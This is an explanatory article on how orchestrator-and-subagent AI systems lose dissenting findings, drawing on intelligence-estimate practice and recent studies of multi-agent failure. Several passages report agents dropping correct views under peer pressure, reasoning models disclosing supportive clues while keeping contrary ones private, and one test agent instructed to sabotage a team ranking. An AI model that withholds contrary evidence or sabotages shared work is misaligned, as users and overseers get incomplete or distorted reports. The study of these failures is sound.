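# Keeping Dissent Visible When One AI Agent Summarises the Findings of Many

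## What happens when one agent writes up the findings of many?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a file reader. In a multi-agent system, several agents share one task. Commonly, one agent, the orchestrator, divides the question and writes the answer, while the others, the subagents, each investigate a part. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding tools, can work this way, and so do research systems that search many sources at once. The person who asked usually reads only the orchestrator's answer.

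One subagent may find something that contradicts what the others found. If the final answer omits that finding, it shows a false consensus, meaning agreement that the underlying findings do not support. US intelligence agencies have faced a similar problem since 1950, when they began writing joint estimates for the President. Over the decades, they developed procedures for printing a minority view next to the main one. Those procedures are a useful but limited precedent for AI systems.

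### From one question to one answer

The orchestrator first divides the question into parts and writes each subagent a message describing its part. A subagent in Claude Code starts with a fresh context (the text a model works from when it produces its next words), according to Anthropic's documentation for the tool, *Create custom subagents*. It does not see the user's earlier conversation or the files the orchestrator has already read. It works from the message, some standing project instructions and whatever it finds for itself. An exception is the "fork", which inherits the whole conversation so far.

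Several subagents then search and read in parallel, mostly without seeing one another's work. In *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, Anthropic advises against using subagents for work that needs coordination, because they report to the main conversation and cannot talk to one another. According to the current documentation, however, a subagent with the messaging tool can write to other named agents in the session.

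When a subagent finishes, it condenses its work into a report, which may reduce dozens of files to a page. This step is the handoff. The orchestrator then combines the reports into one answer, a step called the synthesis. In Claude Code, subagents can start their own subagents, down to five levels, so a finding from the lowest level passes through five handoffs before it reaches the orchestrator.

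A finding can be lost at the handoff or at the synthesis. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which calls the orchestrator the "lead" and the subagents "workers", illustrates the first case with two documents that give different revenue figures for the same company and year. One worker reports the first figure. Another reads the second figure but leaves it out of its summary, so the lead cannot detect the conflict. The second worker's summary can still be accurate about the documents it read, and the figure looked unremarkable because the conflicting one was in the other worker's context. In the paper's tests of compulsory delegation, workers passed on both sides of a contradiction for only about a third of the conflicting pairs they had read between them.

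A finding missing from the summary often still exists in the original agent's record. Claude Code keeps each subagent's transcript on disk for 30 days by default, and *Subagents*, OpenAI's guide for Codex, describes a command for opening an individual agent's thread. But readers have to suspect a gap before they go looking, and a smooth summary gives them no reason to suspect one.

### Why the reports have to be short

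One agent could in principle read everything itself, but its context is limited, and the quality of its work tends to fall well before it reaches that limit. OpenAI distinguishes "context pollution", in which intermediate output buries the useful information, from "context rot", in which performance declines as less relevant material accumulates. Subagents keep this material in their own contexts. They also save time by working in parallel, and they can make it possible to do jobs that would be too big for one agent, such as analysing a document several million tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). However, they use more tokens in total, since each subagent does its own reading and reasoning.

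Condensing is much of what subagents are for. Anthropic warns that many subagents returning detailed results can fill up the context they were meant to save. An engineer who tells every subagent to send back everything loses much of the benefit of using them.

A short report can still include the exceptions if the subagent's instructions specify them. One of Anthropic's sample instructions has a subagent run a set of software tests and report only the failures, with their error messages, which leaves out nearly all the output. An instruction to "summarise the environmental condition of the site" has no such rule, so a subagent may reasonably treat one odd document among forty as noise.

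Anthropic also notes that parallel research works best when the lines of inquiry do not depend on each other. But a contradiction is a relation between two findings, so a question that seemed to split into five independent parts may contain a dependency that no one could have known about beforehand. Giving subagents separate contexts makes an objection easier to lose, but it also makes an independent one more likely, because a subagent that has not seen the earlier discussion does not inherit its assumptions. Anthropic therefore recommends a fresh subagent for reviewing finished work.

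### An invented example: the factory

Suppose a company is considering buying a factory and wants to know whether the land is clean, because the buyer may have to pay for any cleanup. An orchestrator gives the question to five subagents. The first reads the regulator's permits and inspection records. The second reads a site assessment that the seller commissioned in 2019. The third examines groundwater tests, and the fourth traces the site's history through maps, photographs and news reports. All four find the land clean.

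The fifth subagent goes through the seller's old papers and finds a soil survey from 1991. The surveyors drilled twelve boreholes and found solvent in one, beside a paint shop that no longer stands. The subagent finds no record of a clean-up and concludes that the buyer should not treat the land as clean.

A smoothed answer might read:

> The land appears clean. Regulatory records, a 2019 site assessment, groundwater tests and the site's history show no significant contamination. As with any older industrial site, routine environmental checks are advisable before purchase.

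An answer that keeps the dissent might read:

> The land is probably clean, but one finding suggests otherwise. In 1991 surveyors found solvent in one of twelve boreholes, the one beside the former paint shop. The seller's papers contain no record of a clean-up, and the 2019 assessment took no samples there. The other four lines of inquiry turned up no contamination. A new borehole at the paint shop before signing would help settle the matter.

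Both answers reach the same conclusion. An orchestrator can report a dissent without adopting it, and the fifth subagent may well be wrong, since the solvent could have broken down or a contractor could have dug it out and left no paperwork. But the second answer gives the buyer a decision to make about drilling or the price. The first reduces the survey to advice about routine checks, from which no reader could infer that a borehole had solvent in it.

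The second answer also took more work. The second subagent didn't know about the paint shop, so it didn't see why the gap in the 2019 sampling mattered. The orchestrator had to go back and ask where the samples came from.

### Dissent, conflict, doubt and apparent opposition

"Disagreement" covers several situations that need different handling. A dissent is a judgment, given with its reasons, that contradicts the one adopted in the final answer. The fifth subagent's conclusion is a dissent because it rests on a document, a location and an inference that someone can check.

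A factual conflict is a conflict in the evidence, where two sources or reports give incompatible values for the same fact, whether or not any agent has noticed. For example, the seller's index might list the 1991 survey as free of contaminants, while the survey's own table shows solvent in the seventh borehole. If the only subagent to open the archive trusted the index, all five would agree and the conflict would still be there. Zhang and colleagues planted conflicts of this kind by changing a number in some documents but not others, so their results are direct evidence about lost facts and only indirect evidence about lost judgments.

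An agent can be uncertain without disagreeing with any other agent. The third subagent might say its conclusion is tentative because its groundwater tests came from only two wells. The final wording can mix up this kind of doubt with dissent. A buyer who reads "probably clean" cannot tell whether all five agents were a little unsure or four were sure and one objected.

Complementary findings look opposed but can both be true. For example, groundwater can be clean while the soil contains solvent, and ground that contained solvent in 1991 can be clean in 2019 if someone removed it in between. An orchestrator can test for this by restating each finding with its place, its date and the thing measured, then checking whether both can hold at once. In the factory case they can, because the later assessors never sampled the same spot. But the subagents still disagree, because four of them drew a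 conclusion about the whole site and the fifth disputes it. An orchestrator that compared only the measurements would miss this disagreement.

### How US agencies write a joint estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is a formal joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies on one question, such as whether a foreign government is building nuclear weapons. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts and outside experts under the Director of National Intelligence, manages the work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, an archived guide from about 2008, details the process, which has four main steps.

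An officer of the National Intelligence Council writes terms of reference, which define the key questions, assign the drafting and set a timetable. The officer circulates these to the agencies for comment, and one or more analysts then write a draft. The Council reviews the draft before the agencies' experts prepare comments. In the next stage, called coordination, representatives of the agencies meet to negotiate the text. They go through it line by line, according to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*, and the CIA's clandestine service checks for unreliable sources. A board of senior agency representatives, chaired by the Director, approves the estimate. In 2004 a Senate committee said an estimate normally takes four to eight weeks, but one on Iran's nuclear programme, finished in 2007, took seventeen months.

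The sequence is old. Sherman Kent, who for many years chaired the board then responsible for the estimates, began an account of them in 1965 and completed it as a classified study in 1976. Its contents list runs from scheduling and terms of reference through coordination to final clearance, followed by a separate heading for formal dissent.

| Stage | National Intelligence Estimate | Orchestrator and subagents |
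|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | Agencies comment on the terms of reference | The orchestrator writes the assignments alone |
| Drafting | Analysts draft from agency intelligence | The orchestrator drafts from condensed reports |
| Coordination | Agency representatives argue over the wording | Usually none |
| Approval | Senior agency representatives and the Director approve the text | The orchestrator releases the answer |
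| Minority view | Can appear under the agency's name | Appears if the orchestrator includes it |

### How far the comparison goes

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) and an orchestrator's answer each combine the findings of many investigators into a single account for a reader who has no time for the underlying material. The Congressional Research Service (2011) explains in *Intelligence Estimates* that an NIE's conclusions count as the official position of the Director, although the law calls for alternate views wherever the National Intelligence Council considers them appropriate. An orchestrator's answer likewise belongs to the orchestrator, however many subagents contributed, and neither text is decided by a vote. The terms of reference for an NIE and the delegation message to subagents both shape, early on, what the investigators look for.

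Multi-agent systems resemble the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) process least in how they coordinate. In a 2004 review of intelligence work on Iraq, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, a group of senior intelligence officials criticised NIE preparation for consisting mainly of compiling earlier judgments and debating points of disagreement. An ordinary multi-agent system compiles findings without any debate. The officials also observed that an estimate's drafters are usually the analysts whose earlier work goes into it, whereas an orchestrator may not have opened any of the sources.

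Agencies have names, so a reader of an estimate can see that the State Department's intelligence bureau objected, as it did in 2002 over Iraq, and can weigh what that bureau knows. Agencies also persist from one estimate to the next, with budgets and reputations at stake, so they will defend their views through weeks of meetings. But the Congressional Research Service notes that agency perspectives can shape an estimate's conclusions, for instance when a judgment about a threat has consequences for the size of US forces. John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of central intelligence who had been in charge of the estimates, complained that negotiation waters judgments down. A subagent has no budget to protect, so that interest can't distort its dissent, but it also has no one to argue for its view.

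In practice, the agencies' right to object depends on their staff being willing to use it. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that a campaign of firings and clearance revocations is teaching US intelligence staff to stay silent. Subagents have no such right. A subagent normally stops work once it has reported, and it does not see the final text, so it cannot point out that "solvent beside the paint shop" has become "routine environmental checks".

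That is largely a matter of design. Zhang and colleagues let workers contribute to a shared draft in some of their tests. Claude Code can resume a finished subagent with its full history, so an orchestrator could send the fifth subagent the draft paragraph on the land and ask whether it describes the survey fairly. Claude Code's two built-in research agents, Explore and Plan, are exceptions because they run once and can't be resumed.

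## Where does an AI system lose a subagent's dissenting finding?

For the factory's buyer to learn about the 1991 soil survey, a subagent has to find it, state what it shows and put that in its report. The orchestrator then has to include the finding in the final answer. The finding can be lost at any of these steps, and the buyer sees the same answer, with no sign of disagreement, whichever step failed.

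Subagents that work separately usually state their findings only in their reports, so stating a finding and handing it off are the same step. In other systems, the agents read and discuss one another's answers before reporting. An agent in such a system can state a view it doesn't hold, so a dissent may disappear before anyone writes a report. Researchers have measured losses in both kinds of system. The most detailed measurements come from subagents working separately, and in those the largest loss occurred at the handoff.

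### A test with planted conflicts

Zhang and colleagues built their test from 11 due-diligence tasks in Harvey LAB, an open benchmark of legal work. In each task, an AI system reads folders of documents and writes a report on the red flags in them. The researchers planted five to seven conflicts in each task, 73 in all, by altering a recurring figure in some folders but not others. The agents received the ordinary instructions and weren't told that the files had been edited. To pass, a report had to flag the discrepancy and compare the figures accurately. Another language model graded the reports.

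The researchers compared three delegation policies. Under "None", a single agent reads the documents and writes the report. Under "Optional", the orchestrator decides whether to create subagents, can give them overlapping assignments and can read the documents itself. Under "Required", the orchestrator must give each subagent its own share of the documents and may not read them itself. Three models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5) ran every task twice under each policy, which gave 438 chances to catch a conflict per policy. Spending was nearly equal across the policies, so a larger budget cannot explain the differences.

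Detecting a conflict takes both figures, so Zhang and colleagues use a measure called Pair Recall, which gives credit only when both are present. For conflict i, let Gᵢ be the pair of figures and Eᵢ the figures visible at some stage of the work. With N conflicts, Pair Recall at that stage is:

Pair Recall = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[Gᵢ ⊆ Eᵢ]

The bracket equals 1 if both figures are present and 0 otherwise. A pair counts as read even if one subagent read only the first figure and another read only the second. Pair Recall measures only whether the evidence is present, and a separate score measures whether the report flags the conflict.

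The table gives the results of Zhang and colleagues, pooled over the three models.

| Share of planted conflicts for which… | None | Optional | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| the agents, taken together, read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| the subagents' reports contained both | n/a | 12.8% | 24.4% |
| the orchestrator (or single agent) had both | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| the final report contained both | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
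| the final report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

When delegation was compulsory, the subagents found both figures for 68.7% of the conflicts, compared with 50.2% for an agent working alone. Yet conflict detection fell from 16.2% to 13.2%.

Most of the missing pairs were lost at the handoff from subagents to the orchestrator. Subagents had read both figures for 301 of the 438 conflicts but passed on both for only 106 of those (35.2%), a loss of 195 pairs. The orchestrator ended up with 107 complete pairs and flagged 58 conflicts, so another 49 were lost in the synthesis.

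When the two figures were split between subagents, so that neither could see the conflict, at least one figure was missing from the reports in 73.2% of cases. This also happened in 50.5% of cases where a single subagent had read both figures and could have seen the conflict. Dividing the documents better would therefore solve only part of the problem.

### Two figures in one report, or in two

Of the conflicting pairs of figures that reached the orchestrator, it flagged 72.2% (52 of 72) when one contributor supplied both figures and 17.1% (6 of 35) when the figures came from separate contributors. The split pairs do not seem to have been much harder to catch in themselves, since a single agent working alone caught 28.6% of them, compared with 33.3% of the pairs from one contributor.

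A plausible explanation is that a subagent that reads both figures sometimes notices the discrepancy and reports it, so the orchestrator only has to repeat it. When the figures are in separate reports, each looks like an ordinary fact, and the orchestrator has to compare them itself. The experiment does not settle this, because the subagents' own choices determined which pairs fell into which group.

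If the explanation is right, it matters for dissent in the stricter sense. The factory's fifth subagent reports a conclusion as well as the survey, so an orchestrator has a fair chance of noticing the conflict, much as it would if one contributor supplied all of it. The gap in the 2019 sampling is more easily lost, because its meaning depends on a fact that another subagent has.

Delegation causes only part of the loss. The agent working alone had both figures in its context for 220 conflicts but flagged only 71, about a third.

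### Why optional delegation did best

All three models flagged the largest share of conflicts when delegation was optional, but they used the option very differently. Claude Haiku 5.5 created subagents in all 22 of its runs and flagged 30.1% of the conflicts, compared with 15.8% when working alone and 17.8% when required to delegate. The two GPT models created subagents in fewer than half of their runs, and for each of them, the subagents' reports contained both figures in only one of 146 cases. Their scores under this policy (23.3% and 19.2%) therefore mostly reflect the orchestrator reading the documents itself.

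Haiku's result is more informative for designers of systems with subagents. It suggests that delegation can help when the orchestrator can also open the sources and assignments may overlap, but it comes from only one model.

The fall in detection under compulsory delegation needs similar caution. It amounts to 13 conflicts out of 438 and appeared only in the GPT models, where detection fell by 5.5 percentage points each, while in Haiku it rose by 2.1. The conflicts also cluster in 11 tasks, so they are not independent trials, and the authors say future estimates of uncertainty should account for this.

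Zhang and colleagues list further limits. All the conflicts were numerical, and the researchers planted them. "Required" combines three changes (mandatory delegation, separate document shares and a ban on the orchestrator reading sources), so the study cannot separate their effects. The two model families ran in different software. Manual checks found three passes that the grader had awarded for a neighbouring comparison instead of the planted conflict. The researchers also set budgets from spending they had already observed, and for GPT-5.6 under mandatory delegation they chose afterwards which version of the report to grade. These problems could explain a three-point change in detection, but they are much less likely to explain the loss of two thirds of the pairs at the handoff.

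### What gets dropped when reports are merged

The synthesis step can also lose a finding. *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of three agents preparing a software deployment. One agent passes on a critical requirement to use a particular verified software image. A second agent, working from different information, names another image. The third agent merges the two inputs into a complete and valid deployment file that omits the verified image. A test that checks only the finished file would not detect the omission.

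To measure such losses, the researchers planted a unique identifier in one agent's material and checked how far the agents passed on the exact string. In some teams, each agent passed its work to the next in a chain. In others, several agents sent their work to one, as subagents do with an orchestrator. Agents in the converging teams dropped the identifier between 1.6 and 5.0 times as often per step as agents in a chain, depending on the model. In many of the failures, one of the incoming messages contained the identifier but the merged message did not.

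The test tracked identifiers rather than judgments, and its exact-match scoring counted a faithful paraphrase as a loss. The four models were also fairly small, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and Llama lost so much in every arrangement that the effect of merging is hard to isolate. Even so, the result fits the pattern in the document-review tasks. Content from only one of several sources is at particular risk when an agent has to reconcile them.

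### An audit of medical agents

A much larger study of synthesis, *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), deals with medical judgments. It covers six systems in which several agents analyse a medical question and combine their views. In three of them, the agents play clinical specialists. The researchers ran each system on 100 multiple-choice questions from each of six datasets, three with text and three with images. They used four language models for each type of question, for a total of 14,400 cases.

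In MedAgentAudit, a language model first labelled failures in 720 discussion logs, and two clinical experts merged the labels into a list of ten. Another language model, the auditor, then checked all 14,400 cases at fixed points as they ran and recorded which of these failures occurred, without intervening. Three medical experts reviewed 400 of the auditor's judgments. They rejected 48 of the 200 failures it had flagged and found 6 failures among the 200 cases it had cleared, so its figures are approximate, especially the low ones.

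In 5.11% of cases, a minority of agents had the right answer and the system kept the majority's wrong one. That percentage is of all cases, including those in which no agent dissented, so it doesn't measure how often a correct dissenter loses. The rate was 3.75% at the first synthesis and between 17% and 19% at the synthesis and decision steps of the second and third rounds. Part of that rise is probably because several of the systems stop when the agents agree, which leaves mostly disputed cases in the later rounds. In one example, an agent in the role of radiologist correctly saw enlarged ventricles in a scan, two others read them as normal, and the synthesis adopted their reading.

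A more frequent failure was authority bias, in which the synthesis accepts a claim because of the speaker's role without checking it against the case. The auditor found it in 28.76% of cases. Its rate at each synthesis step rose from 35.30% in the first round to 63.23% in the second and 68.75% in the third. In one case, two specialists maintained their reading of a pelvic scan, but the synthesis switched to the answer of the agent labelled as a radiologist. The labels didn't reflect any extra training, since the same language model played every role within a run. An orchestrator that gives its subagents job titles may therefore be giving them authority without added expertise.

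Zhu and colleagues also found disagreements among agents that appeared to agree. Three specialists chose the same answer to one question but relied on incompatible rules for staging lymph nodes, and the synthesis called the difference a matter of terminology. In another case, agents interpreted the same cranial sign in opposite ways, and the reviewing agent wrote that their analyses were consistent. An orchestrator that compares only conclusions would report these agents as unanimous. The auditor recorded neglected contradictions in 5.48% of all cases but at 69.79% of third-round synthesis steps.

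The agents answered multiple-choice, exam-style questions and did not search for evidence. According to the paper, systems with retrieval or other tools may fail in additional ways. A research system with subagents may well have the same kinds of failure, but probably not at the same rates.

### Averaging the expert with everyone else

A team can also lose a dissent by moving only part of the way towards it. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) studied teams without an orchestrator or assigned roles. Four models discussed a problem for four rounds, and then a randomly chosen member gave the team's answer.

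The researchers took one of their tasks from research on human teams. The members imagine a crash landing on the moon and rank 15 items by their importance for survival. One agent was given the expert reasoning behind NASA's own ranking. The teams' rankings still had about 80% more error than the expert agent's, and the result was almost the same whether or not the other agents knew who the expert was. According to earlier research that the paper cites, human teams generally match their expert once they know who it is.

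Compromise may be the reason. In one transcript, the expert declined to move a portable heater up the list, explaining that the crew would land on the light side of the moon and that spacesuits manage temperature. Another agent acknowledged the argument and proposed eighth place as a compromise. In two of the three tasks of this type, teams that compromised more trailed their expert by significantly more (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69). The gap also grew as team size increased from two agents to eight.

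The losses of 8.1% to 37.6% that Pappu and colleagues report come from five standard AI benchmarks, and their yardstick is a demanding one. They compare the team with an ideal that picks a correct member whenever the team has one:

relative loss = (ideal score − team score) ÷ ideal score

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the ideal score was 46.5% and the teams scored 29.0%, a relative shortfall of 37.6%. Telling the team which member had the most expertise on each question raised the score to 35.0%. No real orchestrator knows in advance which member to trust, so 37.6% is better read as an upper limit on what better use of the members' answers could recover.

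Averaging also seems to protect a team from sabotage. In another test, Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the result, and the team's performance barely suffered. They suggest that compromise dilutes a saboteur's influence just as it dilutes an expert's. If so, an orchestrator that deferred to any confident objector would recover some lost expertise but give up some of this protection. It would need a way to tell experts from saboteurs other than how firmly they object.

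### Facts that no agent mentions

The team in the moon exercise heard the expert's objection, but sometimes the decisive facts never enter the discussion. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 problems in which every agent receives the same shared facts plus some information that only it has. The shared facts favour a wrong option, and the agents can identify the right one only by pooling their private information. Nobody tells them that their information differs.

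In one problem, a group of agents must choose whether to evacuate to West City, East Town or North Hill. They all know that the two towns have supplies or shelter, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each of the four agents also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge to West City, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and a huge fire is blocking the truck. None of these facts looks decisive alone, but together they rule out both towns and leave North Hill, which the group can still reach by the driveway.

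Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The models varied widely, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. Human groups had the same difficulty on three of the problems, scoring 38.5% after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start.

Li and colleagues then traced the loss to agents not disclosing what they knew. On 18 of the problems, they made each agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the agents could use the facts once someone had stated them. Adding a "secretary" that summarised the discussion in every round helped much less, raising accuracy to 24.1% and 71.3%. A summary cannot restore a fact that no agent has disclosed, so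 an orchestrator cannot recover a finding missing from its subagents' reports by improving its synthesis alone.

Instructing agents to share all their information was not enough either. In a separate test on three problems, GPT-4.1 agents given this instruction scored 46.7%, while agents given all the facts scored 73.3%. The benefit of discussion also shrank from 35 percentage points with three agents to less than one point with seven, although the problems differed between group sizes and most sizes had only five or seven problems.

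This failure closely resembles the handoff loss in the document-review tasks. The subagent that leaves out an ordinary-looking revenue figure and the agent that never mentions the river level both judge what is relevant without knowing the facts that would make the item matter.

### Agents that give way to the others

Other agents reach a contrary view and then drop it in public. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) gave groups of four agents 480 scenarios from areas such as hiring and financial compliance. Each agent first decided alone whether to proceed, block the case or send it for review. It then saw comments that hinted that the group preferred a particular wrong option but did not mention a vote or majority.

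All nine models were less accurate in public than in private. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy fell the most, by 47.8 percentage points. In 47.3% of its scenarios, at least three of the four agents had been right alone but at most one was still right afterwards. The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 16.4 points, and its groups failed this way in 15.4% of scenarios. When the researchers showed each agent what the others had decided in private, 62% to 100% of the agents that had abandoned a correct answer returned to it, depending on the model. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, so the experiment shows how easily such hints can sway agents, not how often agents produce them.

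Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked in models' internal computations for traces of an agent's original view after it gives way to its peers. They used questions with an unstated intermediate step. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, for example, a model has to identify Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions, and then Madrid. Once the agent had answered correctly, three scripted peers all asserted the same wrong answer, such as Rome.

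As the agent began its second answer, Ni and Zou applied the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal state into words it is ready to produce. They measured how often the original intermediate step ranked among the top 100 word pieces in selected layers, then subtracted the same rate for an unrelated entity. A score of zero would mean that the original step was no more visible than the unrelated entity.

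| Model | Agents that gave way | Original premise, earlier answer visible | Original premise, earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The percentages are for runs in which the agent could see its earlier answer, and both premise scores cover only agents that gave way. In three of the four models, these agents still clearly represented the premise of the answer they had abandoned. When Ni and Zou hid the agent's earlier answer from it, this was true of all four models. Hiding the answer also made three models give way more often, with Qwen3.5-4B rising from 8% of questions to 89%, while Llama gave way less often.

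Ni and Zou caution that representing a premise is not the same as believing it. A model may work out "Spain" again from the question while it writes "Rome". When they strengthened the original premise inside the models, some agents returned to their first answer, but only in the two Qwen models. The internal readings also didn't offer a better way to vote, because in free debate they were generally no more accurate than the agents' stated answers. The tests covered only simple facts that the models already knew. They support the narrower conclusion that a count of agents that agree after discussion can overstate how far the agents agree internally.

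### When silence changes the outcome

Debates without scripted peers show a similar pattern. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer. Individual reasoning errors were most common in the first round, and problems with consensus increased in the second, when agents first saw one another's answers. Reasoning errors were about as frequent in a comparison set of successful debates, but agents agreed too early in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. Across all the debates the researchers tracked, an initially correct minority failed to change the outcome in 13.5% and succeeded in 5.8%.

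In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran debates among ten copies of the same small model. Agents adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time, and conformity was already high when each agent saw only two peers. The final vote then discarded correct answers that some agents had produced, which reduced accuracy by up to 32.3 percentage points.

Discussion does sometimes rescue a correct minority, however. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a simple model of when it can. They compare what an agent states in a discussion with its answer to a separate query that no other agent will see. Three rates matter:

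- c, the withholding rate, is how often an agent that disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- a, the internalisation rate, is how often its private answer then moves to the majority's as well.
- γ (gamma), the net correction rate, is how much more often agents that face open dissent change from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

A small correct minority grows only if open dissent corrects more agents than conformity converts, that is, if (1 − c)γ is greater than ca. Rearranging gives a critical withholding rate:

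c* = γ ÷ (γ + a)

For example, when γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, c* is about 0.55, so the correct minority can persuade the others as long as agents withhold their disagreement less than about 55% of the time. If agents never internalise what they state, a is zero and c* rises to 1, so the group can recover at any withholding rate below 100%.

The model simplifies every question to one right and one wrong option. Tests with nine language models supported its main prediction, with discussion helping less the further a group's withholding rose above its own critical rate. When the researchers forced agents to state the majority's answer whenever they disagreed, the benefit of discussion almost disappeared.

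Models that reason at length before answering withheld dissent less often, but their private answers moved towards the majority more readily, which lowered the critical rate. An instruction to speak up does little for an agent that has already adopted the majority's view. Switching reasoning off made discussion more useful. The reasoning models also disclosed clues that supported their own answer and kept contrary ones private. An orchestrator that reads only the discussion cannot see the contrary clues, even if every agent has stated its conclusion honestly.

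## How often is the dissenting agent right?

How an orchestrator should treat a dissent depends partly on how often dissenters are right. Researchers can measure this on questions with known answers. In one study of three-agent teams, the lone dissenter was right in about a quarter of 2:1 splits. Figures in two other studies imply lower rates, with most agents wrong and at least one right on between 14% and 20% of the questions on which agents disagreed.

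### The arithmetic of a 2:1 split

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, so one agent's mistake makes another's no more likely. A 2:1 split can arise in two ways:

- Two agents are right and one is wrong, with probability 3p²(1 − p).
- One agent is right and two are wrong, with probability 3p(1 − p)².

The 3 appears because any of the three agents could be the odd one out. The dissenter is right only if the other two are wrong, so its chance of being right, given a split, is:

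3p(1 − p)² ÷ [3p²(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p)²] = 1 − p

If p is 0.7, the dissenter is wrong on 44.1% of all questions and right on 18.9%. The agents therefore split on 63% of questions, and the dissenter is right in 0.189 ÷ 0.63, or 30%, of those splits. This equals a single agent's error rate because the dissenter's vote cancels one of the majority's two votes, leaving one agent's answer.

If every agent is right 70% of the time, the dissenter's chance of being right depends only on the margin of the vote. A 4:1 split has a margin of three votes, so the odds that the dissenter is right are (0.3 ÷ 0.7)³, a probability of about 7%. When agents differ in accuracy, the dissenter can be more likely to be right than the majority. For example, an agent that is right 90% of the time is right in 62% of the cases where it disagrees with two agents that are each right 70% of the time.

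### When agents share their mistakes

Language models often make the same mistakes, for instance because they share training data. For two models with error rates e₁ and e₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often both are wrong:

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ√[e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)]

Two models that are each wrong on 30% of questions are both wrong on 9% of them if their errors are independent. If the correlation between their errors, ρ (rho), is 0.4, both are wrong on 17.4%.

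Correlation only sometimes makes a dissenter more likely to be right, depending on which agents share which mistakes. In each row of this invented example, every agent is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question.

| How the errors are related | 2:1 splits | Dissenter right, given a split | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | 30% | 3% |
| Half the questions are easy (90% accuracy) and half are hard (50%) | 51% | 39% | 6% |
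| All three fail together on a tenth of the questions | 47% | 22% | 11% |
| Two of the agents always give the same answer | 42% | 50% | 9% |

When questions vary in difficulty, most splits come from the hard ones, where the majority is less reliable. When all three agents share a blind spot, they make the errors it causes unanimously, and the majority is more likely than the dissenter to be right in the splits that remain. When two agents are effectively copies, their two votes provide only as much evidence as one, so the dissenter is as likely to be right as they are. In all three cases, errors are correlated, so the agents are also unanimously wrong more often, with no dissent to report.

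Questions with more than two answers usually favour the majority, because two wrong agents can outvote a right one only if they choose the same wrong answer. Let s be the probability that they do. Leaving aside questions that all three get wrong, the dissenter is right with probability:

s(1 − p) ÷ [p + s(1 − p)]

If each agent is right 70% of the time and wrong agents are equally likely to choose any of three wrong options, two wrong agents agree a third of the time and the dissenter is right in 12.5% of splits. Real models agree on wrong answers more often than that. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option exam questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. At that rate, the dissenter is right in about 20% of splits. More accurate models also shared more errors,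 even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

### Why more agents add little

An orchestrator can always ask more agents, but their votes are worth less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation between their errors, φ (phi), into a number of independent votes:

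effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)φ]

With a correlation (φ) of 0.391, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Five models were already worth 1.96, and adding more similar models could never raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

Copies of one model do even worse. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from a single model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. By the same formula, nine agents running one model count as about 1.2 independent votes, and a thousand would count as fewer than 1.3. A 4:1 majority among such agents may therefore be little more evidence than one agent's answer.

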